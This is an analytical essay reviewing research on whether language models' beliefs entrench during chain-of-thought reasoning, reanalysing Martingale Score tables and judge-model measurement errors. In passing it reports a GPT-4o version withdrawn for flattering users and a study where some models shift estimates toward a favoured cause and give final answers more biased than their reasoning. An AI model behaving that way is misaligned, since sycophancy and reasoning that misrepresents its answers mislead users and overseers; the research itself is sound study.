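The average score per step for a model reasoning alone is 0.031 in forecasts, 0.086 in paper reviews and 0.100 in matters of opinion. If the pivot is 0.5 and the same line applies at every step, a belief that starts at 0.70 would reach about 0.74 after six steps in a forecast, 0.83 in a paper review and 0.85 in a matter of opinion. Akke and colleagues summarise this finding as beliefs drifting back toward the prior, but such a drift would make the slope negative.

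The paper's most consistent result is that the score was higher for opinions than for forecasts. This was true in 35 of 36 comparisons, each of which kept the model, method and instructions the same. He and colleagues write that the score for opinions is "always higher", but there is one exception. When two copies of DeepSeek R1 debated under the critical-thinking prompt, the score was −0.062 for opinions and +0.012 for forecasts, though neither figure was significant.

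They take the gap as a hint that entrenchment is worse on questions of judgement than on questions of fact. This would be unfortunate, because opinions can't be checked against outcomes. But the priors could also explain part of the gap, since M shrinks when beliefs start near 0 or 1, and many forecasting questions are about events that are plainly unlikely. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to compare forecasts and opinions that start from similar beliefs.

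### When the instructions demand one-sidedness

The next table averages the six models' scores under each system prompt, keeping their plus and minus signs.

| System prompt | Forecasts, alone | Forecasts, debate | Opinions, alone | Opinions, debate | Paper reviews, alone | Paper reviews, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.031 | −0.014 | +0.100 | +0.092 | +0.086 | +0.123 |
| Critical thinking | +0.018 | −0.008 | +0.095 | +0.041 | +0.087 | +0.165 |
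| Prior-conforming | +0.062 | −0.009 | +0.112 | +0.083 | −0.002 | +0.140 |
| All three | +0.037 | −0.010 | +0.102 | +0.072 | +0.057 | +0.143 |

The prior-conforming prompt should have produced the most entrenchment, and in forecasts by a single model the score passed this check. The prompt doubled the average score and raised it for every model except Gemini, with GPT-4o going from 0.002 to 0.090. On matters of opinion the prompt made little difference, with three models scoring higher and three lower. In paper reviews the score failed the check. Under the prompt, GPT-4o scored −0.086, DeepSeek V3 −0.149 and Llama 4 Scout −0.025, and the first two scores were significant. All three were the only negative scores among the 54 for models reasoning alone.

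He and colleagues do not explain the negative scores. One possible explanation is that a one-sided reply leaves the judge with the same belief wherever it starts. Suppose the judge initially gives one paper a 0.40 chance of acceptance and another 0.60, and a wholly favourable review of each raises both to 0.90. The lower belief rises by 0.50 and the higher by 0.30, so the slope over the whole reply is −1, even though both replies were as one-sided as the prompt required. Alternatively, the model and the judge may start on opposite sides. A model that sticks to its own view would then pull the judge away from the judge's prior, and the model's stubbornness would be scored as overreaction.

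The averages that He and colleagues report hide these reversals because they are averages of absolute values. The reported figures are 0.082 for the prior-conforming prompt, 0.075 for no prompt and 0.072 for critical thinking, with overlapping 95% intervals. With the signs kept, the same table gives 0.064, 0.070 and 0.066, so the prior-conforming prompt has the lowest average instead of the highest. The reported average for paper reviews by a single model, 0.086, matches the table only if the three negative scores count as positive; with the signs kept, it is 0.057. The averages for forecasts (0.037) and opinions (0.103) are almost unaffected, because none of those scores was negative. An average of absolute values is a reasonable measure of how predictable the updates were, but it counts overreaction as entrenchment.

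The critical-thinking prompt did very little. It lowered the average score on forecasts from 0.031 to 0.018, but nearly all of that fall came from Gemini, whose score dropped from 0.076 to 0.007. The other five models averaged 0.022 without the prompt and 0.021 with it. He and colleagues suggest that training has already given models most of the benefit such a prompt could provide. If that means the models have little entrenchment left to remove, their scores of around 0.10 on matters of opinion are hard to explain. It seems more likely that a general warning against bias does little to reduce entrenchment.

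### Debates between two copies

In a debate, two copies of the same model argue for opposite answers to help a less informed observer reach a better view. In the tram line example, one copy would argue that the line will open on time and the other that it will be late.

Debate scores varied by type of question. For forecasts, 12 of the 18 scores were negative and none was significant. For matters of opinion, 17 were positive, but only four were significant. For paper reviews, all 18 were positive and 11 were significant. The highest score in the study, 0.252, came from Llama 4 Maverick debating papers under the critical-thinking prompt.

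He and colleagues nevertheless conclude that debate reduces entrenchment. They base this on a single regression over the pooled updates, in which the type of question, the reasoning method, the model and the prompt each add a fixed amount to the slope. The estimated effect of debate is therefore the same for every type of question. But compared with a model reasoning alone, debate lowered the average score by 0.047 in forecasts and 0.030 in matters of opinion, and raised it by 0.086 in paper reviews. The unweighted averages over all 54 combinations are almost equal, at 0.065 for a model reasoning alone and 0.068 for debate. The pooled regression can still show debate reducing entrenchment because it gives more weight to combinations with more updates or more varied priors.

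The lack of significant results in the forecasting debates is weak evidence that entrenchment was absent, because the debate scores are much less precise than those for models reasoning alone. With no system prompt, DeepSeek R1's forecasting score of 0.021 was significant when it reasoned alone, but its score of 0.056 in debate was not. The standard error must have been at least 2.7 times as large in the debate. A 95% interval around R1's debate score would run from zero or below to at least 0.11, a range that includes more entrenchment than any model showed when forecasting alone.

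The steps may also not be comparable. For a model reasoning alone, a step is a paragraph. In a debate it is presumably a turn, since the judge's instructions leave a blank for the name of the unit. Turns alternate between the two sides, and this alone can lower the score. Suppose each speech for "on time" leaves the judge's belief 0.03 above some middle value, each speech for "late" leaves it 0.03 below, and the middle values vary between questions with a standard deviation of 0.25. A belief above the middle value is then always followed by a fall, and one below it by a rise, which gives an M of about −0.028. This happens without the judge becoming better informed or either copy of the model reasoning less stubbornly. The 12 negative scores in the forecasting debates also average −0.028. He and colleagues report in their appendix that updates in debates are smaller than those in chains of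 thought and fall into two clusters, as they would if the speeches moved the judge's belief back and forth.

A turn may also be longer than a paragraph, which would affect the comparison in the other direction. With no system prompt, the average for paper reviews is 0.086 per paragraph for a model reasoning alone and 0.123 per turn in a debate. If a turn contained as much argument as two paragraphs, 0.123 should be compared with the drift over two paragraphs, which is 1.086² − 1, or 0.18. Debate would then look better in paper reviews as well. Comparing the judge's first and last beliefs would avoid the problem of unequal steps.

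### Differences between models

DeepSeek R1 was the only model that differed significantly from the rest in the pooled regression, and it showed less entrenchment. The most useful comparison is with DeepSeek V3, because DeepSeek trained both from the same base model and trained R1 further with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. When the models reasoned alone, R1 scored lower than V3 in eight of nine combinations. The exception was the paper-review combination in which V3's score was strongly negative. The system prompts also hardly changed R1's scores. On matters of opinion, it scored 0.050 with no prompt, 0.051 with the critical-thinking prompt and 0.053 when told to conform to its prior.

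This could mean that training a model to reason makes it more likely to reconsider. *DERELAB* (2026) tested whether models withdraw a conclusion when they learn of an exception to it. It found significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning. Several models correctly labelled a new fact as weakening the conclusion but still answered that the conclusion followed. Extended thinking suppressed the bias in one model, Qwen3-32B, which is consistent with this interpretation.

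But shorter paragraphs could also explain R1's lower scores, since models trained to reason at length tend to write many short ones. On matters of opinion with no system prompt, two R1 paragraphs at 0.050 each compound to 0.103, close to V3's 0.116 for one paragraph. In forecasts and paper reviews, two R1 paragraphs would produce more drift than one V3 paragraph. He and colleagues do not report how many steps each model takes per reply, so we can't tell from their table whether a reader of R1's full reasoning ends up closer to her starting belief than a reader of V3's. They also say that they did not study reasoning models like R1 systematically.

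A smaller test used a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in the spring of 2025 because it flattered and agreed with users too readily. Reasoning alone with no system prompt, this version scored 0.016 on forecasts and 0.070 on matters of opinion, while the later version used in the main study scored 0.002 and 0.067. With the prior-conforming prompt, the withdrawn version scored 0.080 and 0.139, and the later one 0.090 and 0.146. The two sets of tests used different prompts, but there is no sign that the more sycophantic model was more entrenched. This is not very surprising, since a forecasting question from Metaculus does not include a user's opinion for the model to agree with.

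The abstract of the paper by He and colleagues gives GPT-4o, chain of thought and forecasting as examples of models, methods and subjects that are "more prone to belief entrenchment". The results don't support any of the three well. Forecasting had the lowest scores, as the paper's appendix states. GPT-4o differed significantly only from R1, and its forecasting score of 0.002 is the smallest of all the scores for models reasoning alone. Chain of thought scored higher than debate on two types of question and lower on the third. The appendix also lists a seventh model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as tested, but the main table has no results for it.

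### How much the significance tests can bear

Of the 108 scores, 65 were significant at p < 0.05, and 63 of those were positive. If every true slope were zero, chance would produce about five significant scores. However, He and colleagues describe ordinary least-squares t-tests and do not mention adjusting for having several updates from each question.

Updates from the same reply are not independent observations. The judge's belief at one paragraph is usually close to its belief at the paragraph before, and an argument that pushes the belief up in one paragraph will often continue in the next. A test that treats the updates as independent therefore tends to make the standard error too small. If a question supplies 5.5 updates, the priors within a question have a correlation of 0.9, and the part of the updates the line does not explain has a correlation of 0.3, the proper standard error is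 about 1.5 times the ordinary one. A ratio of slope to standard error of 2.5 then shrinks to 1.7, which is no longer significant. The correction could be smaller in practice, because random variation in the judge's ratings makes successive updates partly cancel.

Some of the smaller scores might lose their asterisks, such as R1's 0.012 in forecasts with the critical-thinking prompt. The pattern for models reasoning alone would probably hold, since 51 of 54 scores have the same sign. But the 54 combinations aren't independent, because they share a judge and three sources of questions. If the judge tends to become more extreme as it reads, all the scores would be higher.

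### Newer models

All six models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, and their makers have since released several generations of successors. No one appears to have published a replication on 2026 models. In the closest work, Akke and colleagues calculated the same slope for five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found it negative. But those models received new experimental data between one belief and the next, so the result does not contradict a positive slope in reasoning without data. *From Drift to Coherence* also uses a different task, testing the martingale property on a model's repeated answers to the same question.

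*Value Leakage* (2026) uses a method closer to the original, but tests for a different fault. A judge model, GPT-5.5, extracted in order each numerical estimate a model considered while reasoning. The questions came in two versions, one where a higher figure would favour a good cause and one where a lower figure would. Some models, including Claude Opus 4.7 at its maximum reasoning setting, moved their estimates further in the direction that favoured the cause as they reasoned, while others, such as Qwen3.6, did not. In every model, the first estimate was less biased than the final answer.

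Drift during reasoning therefore still occurs in some 2026 models, but in these cases it comes from a preference about the answer rather than from the first estimate. The Martingale Score would not distinguish between the two. If the first estimates lean slightly towards the good cause and later ones lean further, high estimates will tend to rise and low ones to fall, and M will be positive. *Value Leakage* also found that the final answers of Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were often more biased than the last estimate in their reasoning. Repeating He and colleagues' study on such models would therefore require measuring the belief in the final answer as well as in the reasoning.

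## Errors that can raise or lower the score

A perfect Bayesian has a Martingale Score of zero if researchers can observe her beliefs exactly. He et al. observe only a judge's ratings of a text, and errors in those ratings can push the score above or below zero even when the updates are correct. Random noise makes a model look less entrenched than it is, so noise can't explain the positive scores of models reasoning alone. Those scores could be partly due to a judge reading the end of a reply before rating its beginning, or to a first guess that is too cautious.

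### Random noise in the ratings

Suppose the judge's ratings are right on average, but each is slightly too high or too low by chance. If the rating of a prior is 0.05 too high, the recorded update is 0.05 too low, because the update is the posterior minus the prior. Recorded updates then tend to be negative after high recorded priors and positive after low ones, which makes M negative. Statisticians call this errors-in-variables bias.

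If e1 is the error in the rating of the prior and e2 the error in the rating of the posterior, then

recorded prior = prior + e1

recorded update = update + e2 − e1

Only e1 appears in both lines, with opposite signs. If the errors are independent of each other and of the beliefs, and each has variance σ², the covariance of update and prior falls by σ² and the variance of the prior rises by σ². A Bayesian's true covariance is zero, so her score becomes

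M = −σ² / (Var + σ²)

where Var is the variance of her true priors. With priors that have a standard deviation of 0.20 and errors that have one of 0.05, this is −0.0025 / 0.0425, or −0.059. Under the same conditions, a model with a true score of 0.10 would score only 0.035.

Akke and colleagues derive this formula and point out that He and colleagues do not mention the bias. They credit Claude Opus 4.8 with noticing the bias during a search for bugs, although its proposed fix did not remove all of it.

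Independent noise therefore cannot explain the positive scores, and correcting for it would raise them. It could explain some of the negative scores. The 12 negative scores in the forecasting debates average −0.028, and a Bayesian whose priors had a standard deviation of 0.20 would get that score from errors with a standard deviation of 0.034.

To remove the bias, Akke and colleagues use the belief one step before the prior as what econometricians call an instrument, a quantity that varies with the prior but does not share its error:

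corrected M = Cov(update, earlier belief) / Cov(prior, earlier belief)

The earlier belief has its own error, but that error appears in neither the recorded prior nor the recorded update. It therefore drops out of both covariances, though it still makes the estimate less precise.

The researchers tested the correction on a simulated Bayesian that searches for a hidden combination of components. It receives noisy reports of how many components match and updates its beliefs exactly by Bayes' rule. They then added random errors to its beliefs, about as large as those they had estimated in their judge's ratings of language models. Over 300 simulated searches, the uncorrected M was −0.035, close to the −0.040 that the formula predicts, and would have wrongly indicated that the simulated Bayesian overreacts to evidence. The corrected M was +0.002, with a 95% interval from −0.003 to +0.007.

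The correction assumes that errors in successive ratings are unrelated. This is plausible for Akke and colleagues, whose judge rates the text from each step of an experiment separately. It is less plausible for He and colleagues, whose judge writes all its ratings of a reply together and might rate several paragraphs in a row too favourably. Errors that persist cause less bias even without the correction, because they partly cancel when one rating is subtracted from another. If the correlation is 0.5 between successive errors and 0.25 between errors two steps apart, the bias in the example shrinks from −0.059 to −0.029 without the correction and to −0.015 with it. The bias stays negative unless the errors grow over the course of a reply.

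The correction also needs three beliefs in a row, so it cannot use the first update of a reply. A second, independent rating of the same prior could serve as the instrument instead.

### A judge that has read the ending

He and colleagues tell the judge to base each rating only on the current and earlier steps, but the judge is given the whole reply and must ignore the later steps. This instruction may not be enough. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) examined how earlier scores shift a judge model's own scores, and tested an explicit warning on one combination of model and task. The warning did not reduce the shift. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists as another known weakness that judge models may overlook errors in the reasoning and look only at whether the final result is correct. Neither finding concerns hindsight directly, but a judge that attends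 mostly to the conclusion is poorly suited to rating the opening as if it had not seen the conclusion.

Hindsight raises M by pulling the recorded prior towards the final belief. Suppose a judge would put the tram line's chances at 0.50 from the question alone, but its rating of the blank entry moves 20% of the way towards its final belief. It then records a prior of 0.59 if the reply brings its final belief to 0.97, and 0.42 if the reply brings it to 0.10. The recorded prior is higher when the belief rises, so it appears to predict the update.

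None of the papers calculates the size of this effect, and the figures in the following calculation are invented. Let a perfect Bayesian's priors have a variance of 0.04 and her updates over a whole reply a variance of 0.02, and let 20% of each update leak into the recorded prior:

recorded prior = prior + 0.2 × update

recorded update = 0.8 × update

The true prior and update are uncorrelated, but the same update now appears in both the recorded prior and the recorded update. Their covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.0032 and the variance of the recorded prior is 0.04 + 0.2² × 0.02 = 0.0408, so M is about +0.08.

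That figure compares the first belief with the last, while He and colleagues' scores are per paragraph, so it may not explain most of their results, although it looks large enough to. If the same total change is spread evenly over six paragraphs, and 20% of the change still to come leaks into each rating, M is only about 0.011 per paragraph. A leak of 50% raises it to 0.016. Larger leaks lower it again, because the recorded beliefs then hardly change. Models reasoning alone with no system prompt averaged 0.031 in forecasts and 0.100 in matters of opinion. Hindsight of this kind could account for a third or even half of the forecasting score, but not much of the opinion score unless the judge's beliefs moved much further than the example assumes.

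Akke and colleagues' correction does not help, because the ending also influences the judge's estimate of the earlier belief. A better solution is to show the judge the reasoning in separate requests, each adding one paragraph, and compare the resulting M with the original. The appendix of He and colleagues' paper contains a prompt for eliciting a belief without showing any reasoning, which could at least supply a first prior unaffected by the ending.

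### A timid first guess

A reasoner may also start too close to 0.5 given what she already knows. If she then works out the right answer, high priors rise and low priors fall, and M is positive. Her updates are predictable, so she breaks the martingale rule, but the error is in her first guess and her reasoning corrects it.

The next example is also an illustration, not a result from the papers. Suppose a first guess goes only 90% of the way from 0.5 to the justified belief. If the justified belief is 0.80, the guess is 0.77, which is 0.27 from the midpoint, and the average update is +0.03. The slope is 0.03 / 0.27, or +0.11, and is the same for every other justified belief. Accuracy improves slightly, as the expected Brier score falls from 0.1609 to 0.1600.

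The table lists other cases. The last column is for a reasoner who makes the correction over six paragraphs, moving away from 0.5 or toward it by the same proportion in each.

| Share of the justified distance covered | First guess when 0.80 is justified | M over the whole reply | M per paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.77 | +0.11 | +0.018 |
| 83% | 0.75 | +0.20 | +0.031 |
| 56% | 0.67 | +0.77 | +0.100 |
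| 125% | 0.875 | −0.20 | −0.037 |

The second row matches the average score for forecasts, and the third row matches the average for matters of opinion. A first guess of 0.75 where 0.80 was justified would fully explain the forecasting score, and a judge that has seen only the question could easily be that underconfident. The opinion score would require a first guess of 0.67, but it is hard to say what a "justified" probability would mean for a question such as whether a moral view is right. An overconfident first guess has the opposite effect, as the last row shows, and could hide real entrenchment.

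A cautious first guess of 0.50 may be exactly right if the judge knows little about the contractor and the reply tells it something useful. The judge will then move up after some replies and down after others, and M will be zero. The first guess is too cautious only if the judge fails to use what it knew from the start.

Accuracy on resolved questions could distinguish a timid start from entrenchment, because reasoning should improve the Brier score if the start was timid and worsen it if the belief is entrenched. He et al. report that beliefs moved slightly closer to the truth on average, which seems to support a timid start. However, they measure this by the absolute distance between belief and outcome, which overconfidence can reduce. If 70% of a set of statements are true, raising the belief in each from 0.70 to 1 cuts the average distance from 0.42 to 0.30, but worsens the Brier score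 from 0.21 to 0.30. They also find worse Brier scores in the forecasting set-ups where M is further from zero, which is evidence against a timid start being the whole explanation. A direct test would compare the Brier scores of the first and last beliefs in the same replies.

### Beliefs near 0 and 1

A belief of 0.95 can rise by at most 0.05 but can fall by as much as 0.95. This asymmetry does not bias the score of a Bayesian whose beliefs the judge records correctly, because rare large falls balance frequent small rises.

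The limits do reduce the score of an entrenched model that starts near certainty. They can also lower a Bayesian's score if the judge avoids the ends of the scale. Suppose the judge never gives a rating above 0.95 or below 0.05. A Bayesian at 0.90 who is equally likely to move to 1 or to 0.80 then appears to move to 0.95 or 0.80, an average fall of 0.025. If she started at 0.90 on half of the questions and at 0.10 on the other half, her score would be −0.06.

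Noise also behaves differently near the limits of 0 and 1. When the true belief is 0.98, a rating can be too high by at most 0.02, so errors there must either be small or, on average, push ratings towards the middle of the scale. Akke and colleagues acknowledge that their model of noise is only approximate there. When they repeated their simulation with many more beliefs close to 0 and 1, the corrected M was +0.0003, with an interval that included zero. The limits therefore tend to lower M or leave it unchanged, so they are, like random noise, a poor explanation for positive scores.

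### What agreement between judges can rule out

He et al. conclude from their checks of GPT-4o that judge bias is highly unlikely to explain their results. Other raters' scores correlate with GPT-4o's at 0.72 to 0.88, which shows that its ratings are not arbitrary. But these correlations do little to rule out errors from hindsight or overly cautious first guesses. The two human raters followed the same procedure as the models, so every rater could see how each reply ended. If hindsight affects them all similarly, it will increase their agreement.

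The correlations also measure agreement about levels of belief, while M depends on changes. If two judges agree that one event is likely and another unlikely, their ratings will correlate highly even if they disagree about which paragraph made a difference. Suppose beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.20, each judge adds independent errors of 0.07, and the true updates have a standard deviation of 0.058, as the six-paragraph example implies. The judges' ratings would correlate at 0.89, but their recorded updates would correlate at only 0.25.

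But some of the disagreement between the judges must be stable. If it were all independent noise of equal size in both judges, a correlation of 0.75 would mean that noise made up a quarter of the variance in the ratings. A perfect Bayesian would then score −0.25, and a measured score of 0.10 would correspond to a true score of 0.47. At that rate, the distance from the pivot would grow tenfold in six paragraphs, which is absurd. More likely, one judge finds some replies more convincing than the other judge does, from beginning to end. Such differences cancel when one of a judge's ratings is subtracted from another.

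The check against human ratings is small. One person rated 195 beliefs from 20 problems and the other rated 173 from 18, but beliefs about the same problem tend to be similar. If each problem counts as one observation, the 95% interval for the second person's correlation of 0.72 is about 0.37 to 0.89.

Calculating M separately from each judge's ratings would be more informative. He and colleagues have the data, since DeepSeek V3 rated more than 3,800 of the same problems, nearly 25,000 beliefs in all. If M stayed the same, that would rule out a quirk of GPT-4o as the cause, but not an error that all judges share.

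To guard against shared errors, a researcher needs a measure of belief that does not depend on a judge. Akke and colleagues infer a model's beliefs from the experiments it chooses to run, and these inferred beliefs had a correlation of 0.76 with the judge's ratings. For forecasts, a researcher could ask the model to place bets at several points in its reasoning.

### Excess movement

Excess movement, which is movement minus the fall in uncertainty, also averages zero for a Bayesian. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) and a 2019 working paper with almost the same title build statistical tests on this fact. Movement adds up over a series of updates, while the fall in uncertainty depends only on the first and last beliefs.

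The working paper gives the example of a person who watches two fair coins land one after the other and wants to know whether both will show heads.

| First coin, second coin | Belief in two heads | Total movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 0.25 → 0.50 → 1 | 0.3125 |
| Heads, tails | 0.25 → 0.50 → 0 | 0.3125 |
| Tails, heads | 0.25 → 0 → 0 | 0.0625 |
| Tails, tails | 0.25 → 0 → 0 | 0.0625 |

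The four cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 0.1875. This equals her initial uncertainty, 0.25 × 0.75, which falls to zero by the end. A person can move more than this on one occasion, but if she did so on average, she would be changing her mind more than what she learned justified.

Excess movement can detect extremization that M does not. If a batch of questions has priors of 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80 and every belief rises by 0.05, M is zero because the rise does not depend on the prior. Excess movement is −0.02, and the negative value correctly indicates that beliefs are moving away from 0.5. Entering each pair twice, once for "yes" and once for "no", would also detect the extremization, raising M from zero to 0.21. If every question had a prior of 0.70, M could not be calculated without these doubled entries, but excess movement could.

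It also limits how much a single series of beliefs is likely to move. Someone who starts at 0.50 has an uncertainty of 0.25, so her expected total movement can't exceed 0.25. Movement is never negative, so the chance that it reaches 5 is at most 0.25 / 5, or 5%. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* proves that this 5% threshold can be lowered from 5 to about 2.07, and its numerical work suggests the true threshold is near 1.31. In a long reply that keeps changing direction, each swing between 0.30 and 0.80 adds 0.25 to the total, so nine swings would pass the proven threshold.

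There is no such limit for too little movement. The tram reply that climbed from 0.70 to 0.80, 0.90 and 0.97 has a total movement of 0.025 and a fall in uncertainty of 0.181, giving an excess movement of −0.156. But a Bayesian can produce a steady climb like this. The working paper's example is a politician who will win unless he makes a gaffe before election day. Every uneventful day raises his chances slightly, and if he wins, his supporters will have become certain in tiny steps. The rare large falls happen in the campaigns he loses. Detecting entrenchment therefore requires many replies.

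Noise also increases excess movement. It adds 2σ² per update, which makes a Bayesian appear to overreact. In one simulation for the working paper, measurement errors with a standard deviation of about 0.05 at a belief of 0.50 raised total movement by about 8% relative to the fall in uncertainty. The increase was small because the simulated person received strong evidence, so her real movement was large. With the small updates of the six-paragraph example, the same errors would make movement about two and a half times as large as it should be.

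Akke and colleagues estimate the noise from consecutive updates and subtract it. A rating that is too high raises the update before it and lowers the update after it, so noise tends to give neighbouring updates opposite signs. In their simulation, the correction reduced excess movement from +0.024 to −0.001. The method treats every such reversal as noise, so if a model really overshoots in one step and returns in the next, the correction will also remove some of that overreaction.

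Whether to remove noise also depends on its source. The working paper argues that if a person's real beliefs fluctuate at random, the fluctuation is itself a departure from Bayesian updating and should be counted in the result. The same applies to a language model that writes 0.70 in one paragraph and 0.60 in the next for no reason, since its readers see both numbers but never see a judge's errors.

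The working paper applied the test to more than 3,400 people who forecast world events, and found that their beliefs moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. Measurement error could explain this excess only if the errors had a standard deviation of 0.13 at a belief of 0.50, which the paper describes as implausible. Measurement error can't explain the entrenchment that He and colleagues reported in language models, because it pushes their scores away from entrenchment.

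When a first guess is too close to 0.5, correcting it moves beliefs away from 0.5, which looks like entrenchment on excess movement as well as on M. There is also little evidence that excess movement is better than M at finding faults. In simulations with 100 series of beliefs, it detected mild underweighting of evidence 63% of the time, compared with at most 14% for tests based on earlier updates or average drift. But the working paper did not compare it with a regression of updates on priors, such as M.

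For questions that have resolved, a researcher can add the outcome as a last belief of 0 or 1, as the working paper did with the human forecasters. This can reverse the sign of excess movement for an entrenched model. If many replies follow the path from 0.70 to 0.97 and 70% of the events happen, excess movement is −0.156 during the reasoning and +0.254 when the outcomes are added. The total is about +0.10, which looks like overreaction, so excess movement needs to be reported separately for the reasoning and the outcome.

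## How models update on evidence from outside

The chains of thought that He and colleagues studied contained no new information. Other researchers have given language models new data between one belief and the next, and they usually find that the models overweight the newest data. There are exceptions in both directions, and some models that reason before answering update almost exactly as Bayes' rule requires.

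### Choosing experiments

Akke and colleagues had five models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi 2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7) search published laboratory datasets for the best result. In one dataset, a chemical reaction can run with any of 12 ligands (molecules that bind to the metal catalyst), four bases, four solvents, three concentrations and three temperatures, which makes 1,728 combinations. In each of ten rounds, the model picks five combinations and receives their measured results. Each round, a judge model reads the reasoning and gives each option, such as a particular ligand, a probability of belonging to the best combination.

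The researchers wrote three versions of each prompt. The first named the chemicals. The second replaced most names with labels such as "ligand_1" but kept properties such as size and charge. The third removed the chemistry altogether, so the model had to find the best combination of, say, a car, an animal and a tree. If prior knowledge of chemistry makes a model resist new evidence, that resistance should be strongest with the first prompt and absent with the third.

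The three prompts made little difference. After the correction for noise, M was negative and excess movement was positive in every round with each one, which Akke and colleagues interpret as overreaction. The analysis covers 13,484 pieces of reasoning from six of their seven datasets.

The model's beliefs moved about three times as far in the first update as in later ones. The researchers conclude that the first results overwrite most of what the model believed. A Bayesian also learns most from the first results on an unfamiliar reaction, so a large first update is not a fault in itself. Better evidence of overreaction is that, in both the first and later rounds, beliefs moved further than the fall in uncertainty justified.

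A model that starts out too sure of its favourites would also produce a negative M, because the data would rightly lower its confidence in them. Akke and colleagues do report signs of overconfidence, including a calibration error of about 0.29 in the judge's probabilities. But they counted a third of all options as good, while the probabilities for 20 amino acids average only 0.05. The average probability would therefore be 0.28 below the average outcome even if the model were not overconfident, so the calibration error is almost no evidence about the model's starting beliefs.

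Overreaction looks different with so many options than it does on a yes-or-no question. Suppose an amino acid appears in the best protein of the first batch and its probability jumps from 0.05 to 0.40, then falls to 0.15 when another amino acid does better in the next batch. That fall moves the probability away from 0.5, which would count as extremization on a yes-or-no question, but here it means the model is less committed to any single option. The results therefore show that models shift probability too quickly from one option to another, but not whether they would grow too confident about a single statement.

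Akke and colleagues say their results rule out entrenchment, which they describe as a drift back towards the prior. A negative M counts against entrenchment as He and colleagues measured it, but not against such a drift. A model that followed each batch of data and then slid back to its original chemical preferences would keep reversing itself, so it would also have a negative M and positive excess movement. The prompt about cars and trees is better evidence against a drift, because the scores stayed much the same when there were no chemical preferences to return to.

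It is also uncertain what exactly the models react to. Their reasoning mentioned exploring new options in 92% of cases, but their choices stayed close to the experiments listed in the prompt. Akke and colleagues call this context-stickiness. To test it, they removed the list of past results and left the model with a statistical tool fitted to the same data. The model then explored uncertain regions about as much as Thompson sampling, a standard exploration method.

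Akke and colleagues discuss an earlier study by Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), which found that open-source models chose experiments no worse when the results were shuffled among the experiments. They suggest that the models may have responded to which experiments were listed, since shuffling the results leaves the list unchanged. If so, part of what looks like overreaction to data may be a reaction to seeing an option mentioned, regardless of how well it performed. M and excess movement cannot separate these two reactions, but calculating them again on shuffled results would.

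The judge can see which experiments the model selects, so a model that deliberately tries something different each round could also look as if it had changed its mind. But the judge did not simply copy the selections, since in 35% of batches the model left out an option to which the judge gave the highest probability.

### When the right update can be calculated

Nobody knows how far each laboratory result should have moved a belief. Coin flips avoid this problem. An observer who starts with no idea of a coin's bias should put the chance of heads on the next flip at

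(heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2)

which gives 0.745 after 75 heads in 100 flips.

In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) showed coin flips one at a time to seven open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, and recorded the probability each model gave to heads. All the models moved in roughly the right direction. The smaller ones often stayed too close to 0.5, while the larger ones often moved too far towards 0 or 1 when the correct probability was still moderate.

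The wording of the question, "Predict the next flip", may explain some of this. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, heads is the best prediction for every flip. A model that names the more likely side will give "heads" a probability close to 1, even if it would put the chance at 0.75 when asked for a number.

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*. By Samanta and colleagues' summary, a model's predictions can come close to the exact posterior when the prompt contains enough flips, and the remaining error comes from the model's prior rather than from how it updates. Samanta and colleagues accept that models can do this, but think they do so only in particular circumstances.

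*Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters* (2025) describes a model as combining evidence much as a Bayesian would, but shrinking the weight of all earlier evidence by a fixed factor at each step. With a factor of 0.9, an observation counts for only 35% of its original weight after ten more have arrived. The model therefore overreacts to new evidence if the coin's bias is fixed. Discounting old flips would be sensible if the bias might change over time, so the model may just be making the wrong assumption about the coin. The study attributes most of the errors to wrong assumptions of this kind.

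### How much evidence a belief is worth

Two people can give the same probability based on very different amounts of evidence. Someone who has seen one head in two tosses and someone who has seen twenty heads in forty should both put the chance of heads at 0.50. After one more head, the first should move to 0.60 and the second only to 0.51.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, used this to measure how firmly nine open models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, held their beliefs. They gave each model 64 coin tosses, either listed one by one or summarised as a count of heads and tails. They then added sixteen new tosses and compared how strongly the model's estimate depended on the old tosses and on the new ones. This comparison gives the number of new tosses that the old belief is worth, which for a Bayesian is 64 in either format.

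The tosses were worth between 20 and 53 when they were written out, and between 9 and 151 when the prompt gave only the counts. The next table applies such figures to a model that starts at 0.50 and then sees 12 heads in 16 tosses, leaving out the small effect of the initial prior.

| What the 64 old tosses are worth | Share of the estimate that comes from the 16 new ones | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
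| 9 | 64% | 0.66 |
| 20 | 44% | 0.61 |
| 64 (correct) | 20% | 0.55 |
| 151 | 10% | 0.52 |

Every model the researchers could measure gave new tosses too much weight after a written-out record of earlier ones, but some gave them far too little after a summary. Qwen3.8-27B treated a written-out record as worth 38 tosses and a summary of the same record as worth 151. Larger models came no closer to the correct value of 64 than smaller ones. The wording of the question also mattered. The largest model treated a summary as worth 9 tosses when asked how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses, and 25 when asked about the next toss.

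Discounting could explain the results for written-out tosses. By my arithmetic, losing about 3% of the old weight with each toss would make 64 tosses count as 20 in this test, and losing about 0.5% would make them count as 53. But discounting only reduces the weight of old evidence, so it cannot explain a summary that counts as 151 tosses.

M would not detect these errors at first. If the old estimate is calibrated, the new tosses will match it on average, so the average update is zero whether the model gives them 10% of the weight or 64%. The errors show up in the next update, when more tosses arrive. An estimate that moved too far tends to move back, which makes M negative, and one that moved too little tends to keep moving in the same direction, which makes M positive.

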